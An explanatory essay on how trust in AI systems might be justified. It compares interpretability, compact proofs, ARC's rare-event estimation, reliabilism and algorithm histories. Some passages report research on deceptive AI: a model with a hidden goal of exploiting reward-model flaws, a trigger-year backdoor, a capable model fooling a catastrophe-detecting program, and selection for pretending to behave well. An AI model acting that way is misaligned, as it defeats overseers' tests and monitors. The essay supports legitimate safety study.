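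The last-digit feature turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. This is better evidence than the trace alone, because the researchers changed the original model and got the effect expected from the proposed mechanism.

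The study also included a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Features representing those flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the flaws were irrelevant to the subject. Supporters of interpretability hope for discoveries like this because a transcript of such a conversation might show no sign of the goal.

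### How a mechanism can shorten a proof

An account of a mechanism can also help with the proofs that the previous view demands. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on the networks' accuracy.

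The networks use attention, which determines how much each number in the input contributes to the output. The network copies whatever it attends to, and adding 1 to a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. With the input 50, 30, 12, 47, about 98 per cent of the attention goes to 50. With 50, 49, 49, 49, only about 53 per cent does, so close numbers are harder.

A proof that ignores the mechanism has to run the network on every input. Knowing how the parts fit together makes most of those runs unnecessary. For example, the researchers showed that if a network is right on a set of simpler inputs, such as 50, 30, 30, 47 and 50, 12, 12, 47, it must also be right on 50, 30, 12, 47. This leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases. Shorter proofs also use the fact that larger numbers receive more attention. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them,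 since those numbers receive so little attention that their exact values hardly matter.

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | How the network's parts combine | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without one refinement | The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

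The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. The shorter proofs give much looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the simplified description matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test an explanation, since a wrong or vague explanation will produce a loose bound.

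The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Every simplification of the network leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. Suppose 100 such errors, each of size 0.01, affect a score. If their signs are random, they will usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof that contains no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that control attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. The errors would have more opportunities to accumulate in a network with many layers, so the method's success with one layer is weak evidence that it will work for a language model.

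### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, is developing such estimates. ARC wants to be able to calculate how often a network will do something catastrophic without having to observe a catastrophe first.

Testing is poorly suited to rare events. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18), and a tester would need about 10^18 random inputs to measure it directly. Someone who knew that the three conditions were independent could measure the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, using about three million inputs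 in all.

An event this rare may still matter, because it can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests with no sign of that year would never reveal the problem.

ARC's goal is an estimator that works from the weights and an explanation of the network's structure. With the computing time that N test runs would take, its average squared error should be no more than

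(variance of the network's output)/N,

which is what N random tests would achieve. ARC calls the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. It expects such an estimator to do much better than testing on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. The explanation would be for a computer, and could be as long and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. ARC hopes an algorithm could build it up during training, for roughly the cost of the training.

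A single unit illustrates how to estimate a network's average output without running it. Suppose the unit computes max(0, 3x − 4y), where x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 3x − 4y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Given this input distribution, the calculation needs only the weights 3 and −4. If we instead averaged the unit's output over 10,000 random inputs, the typical error would be about 0.03.

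Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. The algorithm in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* carries a summary of the distribution from layer to layer, including averages, variances and correlations among several units at once. (An MLP is a plain layered network like those described earlier.) On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate, with an error below 30 per cent, probabilities 100 times smaller than a comparable number of random tests could detect.

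These networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC's method relies on this, because training can create complicated correlations that the summary leaves out. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following the network through training, to be much harder. The algorithm also often took longer to run than testing, since the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware. The result is therefore evidence that predicting a network's behaviour from its weights can beat testing in principle, but the method cannot yet be used to check any system in use.

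### How far interpretability can be relied on

Lindsey and colleagues found that their traces of language models gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence for a safety case, because their methods could easily have missed a problem.

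A calculation shows why. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an inspection would find such a goal one time in four. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.1 × 0.75)/(0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7 per cent.

An inspection that caught 99 such goals in 100 would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. The interpretability debate is largely about whether researchers can get from the first kind of inspection to the second.

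Neel Nanda, who was first author on the clock study and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability could provide highly reliable checks on systems much more intelligent than people. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that no current line of research was likely to produce such checks. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Interpretability tools make errors, researchers have no known right answers to compare their results with, and it is very hard to prove that a network contains no deception anywhere. Nanda thought advocates were right about the weaknesses of testing but had overlooked equally serious weaknesses in their own methods. He recommended combining interpretability with other imperfect safeguards, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

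His team acted on a similar judgement. In late 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering toward problems where it could measure its progress on today's models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that research judged this way will favour whatever improves the measurement, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A commenter on the team's announcement argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful.

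Defenders of the stronger view have also answered Nanda. One reader of his post proposed that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another suggested building a new model from the understood parts. Nobody would then need to use the original, so nobody would have to prove that it contained no deception.

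Nanda agreed that this might work with a strict enough definition of understanding. But he worried that the understood part would be a very long list of rules of thumb, which could interact in unexpected ways even if each made sense alone. He also doubted that anyone could understand a model that well. Another commenter knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

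A different defence is that testing has a limit that interpretability might not share. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test that developers can run, testing can't tell them apart, but their mechanisms must differ somewhere. This is a good reason to look inside, but it doesn't show that researchers will recognise the difference when they see it, which is the step Nanda doubts. He is also less certain than his title suggests, since he calls predictions about future research highly questionable and says he can't foresee what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. Lindsey and colleagues think that improving their methods can close the gap.

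### What a complete account would leave out

Even if researchers could describe every step a network takes, they would still need to know whether it computes the right thing. A shop that used the modulus-113 network to add up a bill of 60 and 70 would get 17. The clock procedure explains exactly how the network reaches 17, but to see that 17 is wrong, someone has to know that the shop wanted ordinary addition.

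Proofs and estimates based on the mechanism both depend on a correct specification of what to measure. Gross and colleagues can prove a bound on any measure of performance that someone has specified exactly, and specifying one is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. ARC's estimates need a program that decides which outputs are catastrophic, and ARC acknowledges that a sufficiently capable model might find ways to fool that program. The estimate could then be accurate about how often the program flags an output but wrong about how often outputs are catastrophic.

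One commenter on Nanda's post feared that even very successful interpretability could leave people with a dangerously misaligned system if they hadn't solved the rest of the problem. Another pointed out that a search for hostile intentions would miss a system that took away people's freedom because it had concluded that this was for their own good. In the coin-collecting games, a mechanism-level account could show that a policy pursues gold-coloured objects instead of points, but a developer would still have to decide which it should pursue.

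## The view that a record of reliable performance is enough

Most people who use a chess program know nothing about its search or scoring function and trust it because it wins. Some engineers and philosophers think such trust can be fully justified. They hold that if a system has performed reliably in suitable tests, people are justified in relying on it for similar work, even if nobody has an ideal for it, a theorem about it or an account of its mechanism.

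### Cannell's case from computer graphics

Jacob Cannell put the engineering version of this view to Soares in 2015, in the discussion of MIRI's essay. He contrasted an older kind of computer science, which looks for exact solutions, with fields such as computer graphics, simulation and machine learning, where every method is an approximation and what matters is how much accuracy it gives for the computation it uses. Graphics programmers start with a few simple principles, such as dividing space into nested cubes to treat some regions more coarsely than others. They then add many special methods for particular patterns. According to Cannell, nobody tries to prove that a new technique is better than an old one, because the trade-offs are too complicated. People find techniques by intuition and judge them by experiment.

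Cannell wanted to handle safety the same way. Developers could build a population of a hundred AI systems with roughly the abilities of children, see which designs behaved well, and base later systems on those. They would keep measuring good behaviour as the systems became more capable. He thought a guarantee of safety might be impossible, but pointed out that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human populations either.

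His example supports him less than he suggests, because graphics has an exact ideal. In 1986 James Kajiya published the rendering equation, which in words is

light leaving a point toward the viewer = light the point emits + total over all directions of (light arriving × share reflected toward the viewer).

Light arrives from infinitely many directions, and in each direction it comes from another point to which the same equation applies. Path tracing, a version of which Cannell mentions, estimates the total by following random paths of light. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of paths, so using 100 times as many paths reduces the noise to a tenth. Programmers choose their shortcuts by experiment, as Cannell said, but they can compare the results with an accurate picture that takes longer to compute.

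Soares replied by citing the history of expert systems, programs of the 1970s that reasoned from databases of logical statements using many ad hoc rules. Their builders could also have said that the world was too uncertain for anything but heuristics. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, in which a graph shows which uncertain facts depend directly on which others. Suppose a burglary or an earthquake could set off an alarm. If the alarm rings and we then hear of an earthquake, a burglary becomes less likely. An expert system would need a special rule to draw this conclusion, but in a graphical model it follows from the laws of probability. Soares thought AI still lacked other tools as important as these models.

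Cannell answered that graphical models had quickly displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, computer vision and speech recognition, hand-built systems remained dominant for decades until neural networks began to replace them. He also argued that a simple ideal has endless approximations, and that the efficient ones tend to be more complicated than the ideal. For example, a tournament chess program is much longer than a program for perfect play.

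Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI system built its model of the world. He expected the programmer to explain the algorithm, and asked whether Cannell instead expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell did expect neural networks, but he thought their programmers would know in some detail what the networks' circuits were doing.

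The answer that Soares doubted fairly describes the most capable language models in 2026. Their developers understand the training method, but the tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that they can still explain little of what training produces. Cannell was therefore right that the field could make a lot of progress through experiment without new foundations, but too optimistic about how well people would understand the result.

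His plan for safety has had no comparable success. Another participant objected that an AI system might behave well only until people trusted it, in which case selecting the best-behaved designs could select the best at pretending. Soares accepted that neural-network researchers could have got quite far with improvised substitutes for probability theory, but thought they would have found it harder to design reliable systems.

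### What reliabilism asks for

Reliabilism, a philosophical theory that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, supports Cannell's attitude. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, even if they don't know how eyes work. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally take this view of machine learning without realising it, which would explain why they adopt systems they can't inspect.

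Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, defended opaque medical systems in 2019 by pointing out that much of medicine is already opaque. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled explanation. A controlled trial can show that a drug works even if no one knows how.

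London also gave cases in which a plausible mechanism misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the control group. London concluded that always preferring a simpler system to a more accurate one would be a "lethal prejudice".

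London discusses a difficult case for his own view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. London answers that the network was reliable at predicting deaths under normal care, but nobody had tested it for deciding who needed care. He would restrict each system to the exact task for which it has been validated, and compare it with current practice in trials before doctors use it.

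This is a good rule, but someone has to notice that the two tasks are different. In the pneumonia project, researchers found the pattern by reading the rules of a simpler model trained on similar data. In a trial, they might have found it only after patients had died.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified confidence or protection against discrimination, and that they can often get these things in other ways. For instance, developers can check for discrimination by comparing a system's error rates for different groups.

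The most developed version of the view is computational reliabilism. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that doctors are justified in believing an AI system's results if a reliable algorithm produced them, meaning one whose results are trustworthy most of the time. The paper also argues that explanation tools only move the problem of justification to the tools themselves. If one program diagnoses skin cancer and a second produces a heat map of the parts of the picture that mattered, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first.

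That argument shows that an explanation needs evidence of its own, which researchers can sometimes provide. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, swapped a feature inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and got the change in output that their explanation predicted. Durán and Jongsma say that explanations can add to the case for a system's reliability.

### More than a track record

Reliabilism requires more than a list of past successes. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. A chess program that had only stored the best moves for a thousand test positions would have a perfect record on those positions but no propensity to play well in others.

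To judge the propensity, Durán looks for three kinds of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, including accuracy, validation against data and the past success of similar methods. The second is the use of sound scientific concepts and expert knowledge in the design. The third is scrutiny by other people, who may try to replicate the results or argue against them. None of these requires anyone to trace how the algorithm reached a particular output.

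Durán's main example is a classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the classifier scored 0.954 on a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still thinks that nobody is justified in believing the classifier's verdicts. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang had no scientific grounds for connecting criminality with the shape of a face.

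Most readers will agree with him about the classifier, but his reason conflicts with the claim that a record is enough. If a system can be unjustified because no sound theory connects its inputs to its outputs, then justification depends partly on theory. This standard also complicates London's example of medicines, since doctors once had no theory connecting aspirin with pain relief. The cases may differ because a randomised trial rules out most other explanations for a patient's recovery, while a high score on a collection of photographs could still have many other explanations.

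A system with a good record may also be reliable only in the settings that record covers. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, note that models with impressive accuracy in training often fail in spectacular or unexpected ways in use. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgement.

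Even within one hospital, the more reliable judge may depend on how we group the cases. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses this point against the proposal that, when a doctor and a system disagree, people should defer to whichever is more reliable. Suppose that they have both diagnosed 1,000 patients:

| Patients | System correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with common symptoms | 873 (97%) | 828 (92%) |
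| 100 with unusual symptoms | 67 (67%) | 92 (92%) |
| All 1,000 | 940 (94%) | 920 (92%) |

The system is more reliable overall, but the doctor is more reliable for a patient with unusual symptoms. Neither row is the "true" reliability. To decide which row to use, we need a reason to think the symptoms matter. Knowledge of the disease or of how the system works could provide that reason.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys has raised a different problem, about errors that are very rare but extremely bad. A program for identifying suspects might almost always be right but once pick out somebody who looks nothing like the person in the picture. This error barely changes the program's accuracy, yet Humphreys thinks it could make us stop calling the program reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends reliabilism against this objection.

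Such an error may do great harm, which is a reason for caution even if the program is as accurate as we thought. It may also be evidence that the program has been using something other than the face, in which case its record is a poor guide to what it will do next. A reliabilist can accept both points, but only by considering what the errors are as well as how many there are.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, build the first of these concerns into the theory by arguing that nobody can assess the reliability of such a process without considering the people involved and the ethical stakes. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks that opacity in medical systems is a problem when it makes it harder to get results that carry over to new patients, or harder for doctors and machines to make good decisions together. For example,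 a system that is right 95 per cent of the time may help patients less than one that is right 92 per cent of the time, if doctors can see the second system's reasoning. If doctors catch none of the first system's mistakes but correct half of the second's, and change no correct answers, the second system leads to the right result for 96 per cent of patients.

Reliabilists can include this too, since they can measure the record of the doctor and the system together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes this, and treats a team's advantage over its members as one indicator of reliability among others.

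All these measurements require a way to check whether an output was right. Doctors can often check a diagnosis by waiting to see how the patient's condition develops, but astronomers who use machine learning to make images of black holes have no other image to check theirs against. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies computational reliabilism to their work, but says that what they learn from the opaque models is grounded in existing physical modelling that is not opaque.

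A gap also remains between believing an output and acting on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that reliably predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Doctors can all trust the prediction and still disagree about treatment, because some would give antibiotics at once while others would wait for symptoms to avoid side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues replied in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that this gap still left reasons for fear. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that people affected by a decision usually lack the expertise to judge a model's record, and that a reliable model may still be unfair or illegitimate for a public institution to use.

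### Turbo codes

Reliabilists can also point out that several important algorithms worked well before anyone could explain why. Turbo codes, which protect digital messages from noise, are a famous example.

A radio receiver can mistake a 0 for a 1, so engineers send extra bits that help it correct errors. In 1948 Shannon proved that each level of noise limits how much information can get through with as few errors as one likes. His proof relied on random codes that no practical receiver could decode. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented codes that came close to Shannon's limit. With about 17 per cent more energy per bit than the limit requires, only about one bit in 100,000 came out wrong. Many specialists doubted this result until other groups reproduced it.

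The sender encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits shuffled. The receiver has a decoder for each version and alternates between them. Suppose the signal for one bit gives odds of 3 to 1 that it is a 1. The first decoder finds evidence that doubles the odds and passes this factor on, so the second decoder starts from 6 to 1. The second decoder finds a further factor of 4, which raises the odds to 24 to 1. It passes back only its own factor of 4, so that the first decoder's evidence isn't counted twice.

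Multiplying the factors is correct if the pieces of evidence are independent. After a few rounds they are no longer independent, because each decoder's evidence depends on what it received from the other.

Engineers already knew that a perfect decoder would choose the most probable value of each bit given the whole signal. But for the blocks of 65,536 bits used in 1993, a brute-force calculation would have to cover about 10^19,728 possible messages. Engineers lacked an approximation argument, a reason to think that taking turns would bring the decoders close to the perfect decoder's performance.

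Part of the explanation came in 1998, when Robert McEliece, David MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng showed that turbo decoding was a case of belief propagation, Judea Pearl's method for passing evidence around a graphical model. Pearl had published it about a decade before turbo codes appeared, but their inventors had not used it. Belief propagation gives exact answers if the graph has no loops. The graph for a turbo code has many, so identifying the algorithm did not prove that it worked.

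Around 2000 Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss found what the method computes when there are loops. If it settles down, it does so at a stationary point (a place where small changes make no first-order difference) of a quantity from physics called the Bethe free energy:

F = Σₐ Σ bₐ ln(bₐ/fₐ) − Σᵢ (dᵢ − 1) Σ bᵢ ln bᵢ.

Each constraint a links several bits. The term bₐ is the probability that the decoder gives to a combination of their values, and fₐ is the weight that combination gets from the constraint and the signal. For a single bit i, bᵢ is the probability of each value and dᵢ is the number of constraints that include the bit. The second part corrects for counting the same bit in several constraints. Minimising F gives the exact probabilities if there are no loops, but otherwise F only approximates the quantity that would give them. The result therefore describes the decoder's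 target but gives no bound on its error.

This theory changed practice, although mobile-phone standards had already adopted turbo codes. Engineers returned to low-density parity-check codes, which belief propagation can also decode. Robert Gallager had invented these codes in the early 1960s, but most people had since forgotten them. Thomas Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke worked out how to predict the performance of very long versions, and designers used the predictions to get even closer to Shannon's limit. Fifth-generation mobile networks use these codes for data. This history gives both Cannell and Soares some support, because engineers found a method without Pearl's theory, and the theory then helped them improve on it.

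### The simplex method

George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, solves linear programs, which are problems of finding the best value of a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. For example, a factory owner might want to maximise profit, 3x + 2y, when x + y can be at most 4, x can be at most 3, and neither x nor y can be negative. The allowed points form a four-sided figure. The method starts at the corner (0, 0), moves to (3, 0) for a profit of 9, and then to (3, 1) for a profit of 11. It stops there because no neighbouring corner has a higher profit.

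In linear programs, a corner that beats all its neighbours is the best point overall, so the method has always had a proof that its answers are right. Anyone can also check an answer without trusting the program. Here, twice the first limit plus the second gives

3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x ≤ 8 + 3 = 11.

No plan can therefore earn more than 11.

The method had no good guaranteed limit on its number of steps. In practice it usually needed only a few times as many steps as there were constraints. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published problems with n variables on which Dantzig's version visits all 2ⁿ corners, which is about 10^15 corners for 50 variables.

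In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation, which they called smoothed analysis. They took an arbitrary problem, added small random changes to its numbers, and proved that the average number of steps was then at most polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ measures the size of the changes. Slight noise is therefore enough to destroy the bad examples. The original bound was enormous, and later researchers reduced it. In 2025 Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts proved a bound that grows like σ^(−1/2), where the previous best had grown like σ^(−3/2). Making the noise 100 times smaller raises the older bound by a factor of 1,000 and the new one by a factor of 10. They also showed that no version of the simplex method could have a much better dependence on σ.

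The explanation is still incomplete. The theorem covers a version of the method designed for the proof, and the random noise it assumes would remove the many exact zeros found in real problems. Smoothed analysis has had little effect on how people solve linear programs. The bad examples probably mattered more, since they encouraged a search for methods without such worst cases. That search led to the interior-point methods that commercial solvers now offer alongside simplex.

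### Adam and its mistaken proof

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks, in 2014. Ordinary training moves each weight against the slope of the loss. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's slope and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This keeps weights with large slopes from taking steps that are too large.

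Their paper included a proof that Adam's regret grows no faster than √T on convex problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof and gave a counterexample. Suppose that a single weight x must stay between −1 and 1, and the losses 3x, −x and −x repeat forever. They add up to x, so the best choice is −1. Take a simplified Adam that uses the current slope and gives the newest square 90 per cent of the weight in its running average. Once the averages settle into a cycle, it moves as follows:

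| Loss | Slope | Root of the average square | Move, as a multiple of the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −x | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −x | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

The moves add up to about +0.68, so x drifts to +1, the worst possible value. Dividing by the root shrank the one large slope that should have outweighed the other two.

For more than three years, Adam appeared to have a proof of correctness, but the proof was wrong. The discovery made little difference to Adam's users, because the theorem covered only convex problems, training a neural network is not a convex problem, and they had chosen Adam because it trained their networks quickly. Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version of the algorithm, but its proof also contained a mistake, which Phuong Thi Tran and Le Trieu Phong pointed out and repaired in 2019. The new version brought no consistent benefit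 in practice, and most developers kept the original.

Later theory suggests why developers could use Adam without trouble. With a common setting, which gives the newest square a weight of only 0.001, all three roots in the example are about 1.91. The moves then add up to −0.52, and x goes the right way. Each counterexample is a problem constructed to defeat a setting fixed in advance, whereas developers can adjust the setting to suit their problem. Developers had been using long averages for years by 2022, when Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that the original Adam does converge, at least to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, if the averaging is long enough for the problem.

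### Batch normalisation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. During training, a network processes examples in batches. For each unit, the method subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then learns a new scale and offset for each unit. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

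As training changes the early layers of a network, the later layers keep receiving differently distributed inputs and have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and thought their method helped by reducing it.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation in 2018. They added random noise after the normalisation step and kept changing its mean and spread, so the inputs to later layers shifted more than in an ordinary network. If the original explanation were right, the benefit should have disappeared. But these networks trained almost as well as those with normal batch normalisation, and better than those without it. The researchers proposed instead that the method makes the slope of the loss change more gradually, so larger steps are safe.

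Developers adopted batch normalisation without a correct account of how it worked, and they kept using it when the first account failed. A better understanding did eventually matter, because in 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind used research into what batch normalisation does for very deep image classifiers to achieve each of its benefits by other means. Their networks matched the accuracy of the best normalised ones.

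### How far the examples reach

These four histories show that an algorithm can be reliable for years before anyone can explain it, and that a mistaken explanation or proof doesn't necessarily make it less reliable. Even the ideal that best describes the turbo decoder, a stationary point of the Bethe free energy, was not identified until about seven years after the decoder appeared. A rule against using an algorithm until its theory is complete would have kept all four out of use.

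Someone who thinks an ideal must come first can reply that the tasks were already well specified. Shannon had defined what it meant to send a message correctly. A factory's profit is given by a formula, and a developer who tries Adam or batch normalisation can measure the loss and the accuracy on new images. People could easily tell whether the algorithms succeeded, even without a theory of why. Soares put such problems among those that ordinary research would solve. For the diamond-making machine, nobody can write the function that would score the result, so it isn't clear what would count as a success.

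The reply is also right that failure did little harm in these cases. A phone can detect a badly decoded block with a checksum and ask for it again. A planner can stop a program that takes too long, and a developer can restart a training run. When failure can do serious harm, relying on a good record can be dangerous. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that Durán cites as an example of unreliable software, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Some of its software came from an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had caused no such accidents. The Therac-20 had some of the same software errors, but it also had hardware that prevented overdoses, which the manufacturer left out of the Therac-25.

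Medicine shows that people can learn from trial and error even when failures are serious. Drugs can kill people, yet doctors learn which ones work mainly by trying them. They can do this because a trial exposes a limited number of patients and researchers can stop it if the results turn bad, as they did with beta-carotene. Cannell's plan to test AI systems while they are still weak follows the same logic. It depends on the harm staying small enough to stop and on the systems behaving in the test as they would outside it. The second condition isn't a concern when researchers test a vitamin.

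## Whether guarantees about an ideal carry over to its approximations

A system can do well in tests on ordinary cases and still have an error that does great harm once something searches for it. This possibility is the first point on which the four views disagree. People who would start with an ideal solution expect much of what is true of the ideal to remain true of its approximation. Those who demand a proven bound think nobody should assume this. Interpretability researchers would examine the approximation itself, and reliabilists would rely on its track record.

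### An error that optimisation finds

Suppose a delivery robot chooses among 10,000 routes, using a reward function that it learned from examples in which each route appears equally often. The learned function is right about 9,999 routes, whose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The last route crosses thin ice. Its true reward is 0, but the learned function gives it 1. The average error is only 0.0001, which would look excellent in a test. But a robot that takes the route with the highest learned reward drives onto the ice every time. It gets 0 when it could have had 0.9, which is the largest possible regret.

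A robot that searches less hard does better. Suppose it draws some routes at random and takes the one with the highest learned reward:

| Routes drawn | Chance that the icy route is among them | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

This rise and fall is an instance of Goodhart's law, according to which optimising an imperfect measure beyond some point makes the real result worse. Karwowski, Bai and Griffin (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this effect often occurs across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

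Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved a general theorem about such cases in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). One half is reassuring. If the training data give every action in every situation some fixed probability, then a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. For a single choice like the robot's, the reason is simple. The robot can lose at most the sum of two errors, one on the route it takes and one on the best route. If every route has a probability of at least p in the data, these two errors add at least p times their sum to the average error ε, so

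regret ≤ ε/p.

In the example, ε and p are both 0.0001, so the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, the average error would have to be below one in a million.

In the other half of the theorem, the developer first decides what average error is acceptable. There are then realistic data distributions for which a reward function meets that standard and still leads an optimiser to a very bad policy. Such a reward function exists whenever some bad policy stays within situations that make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error. Fluri and colleagues showed that similar problems remain when developers penalise a policy for straying from a reference policy, as they commonly do when training chatbots on people's ratings.

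For language models, p is far too small for the first half of the theorem to help. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, so some of them must have a probability of about 10^(−470) or less.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from results like these that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, because nobody can find the turning point in advance. The robot example supports their claim about the turning point. The robot's best setting is to draw about 100 routes, but if the icy route made up one in a million of the options, the best setting would be about 1,000, so a developer who knew the right figure would already know about the ice. Maier and colleagues also think that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it shows that bad cases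 exist but not how common they are.

### The theory of second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster addressed a more general form of this problem. An ideal outcome usually requires several conditions. They proved that if one condition cannot be met, the best available outcome generally requires departing from the others too. Meeting more of the remaining conditions may therefore make the outcome worse.

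Take a factory that pollutes. Buyers will pay 100 − Q for the last of Q units, each unit costs 20 to make, and the pollution from each unit does 40 worth of harm. The total benefit to society is then 40Q − Q²/2, which is highest at 800, when Q is 40. Two conditions together produce this result, competition between sellers and a pollution charge of 40 per unit. The benefit in each case is:

| | Monopoly | Competition |
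|---|---|---|
| No pollution charge | 800 | 0 |
| Charge of 40 per unit | 600 | 800 |

A monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, which here happens to cancel the overproduction caused by free pollution. If the government cannot charge for pollution, breaking up the monopoly doubles output to 80 and eliminates the whole benefit.

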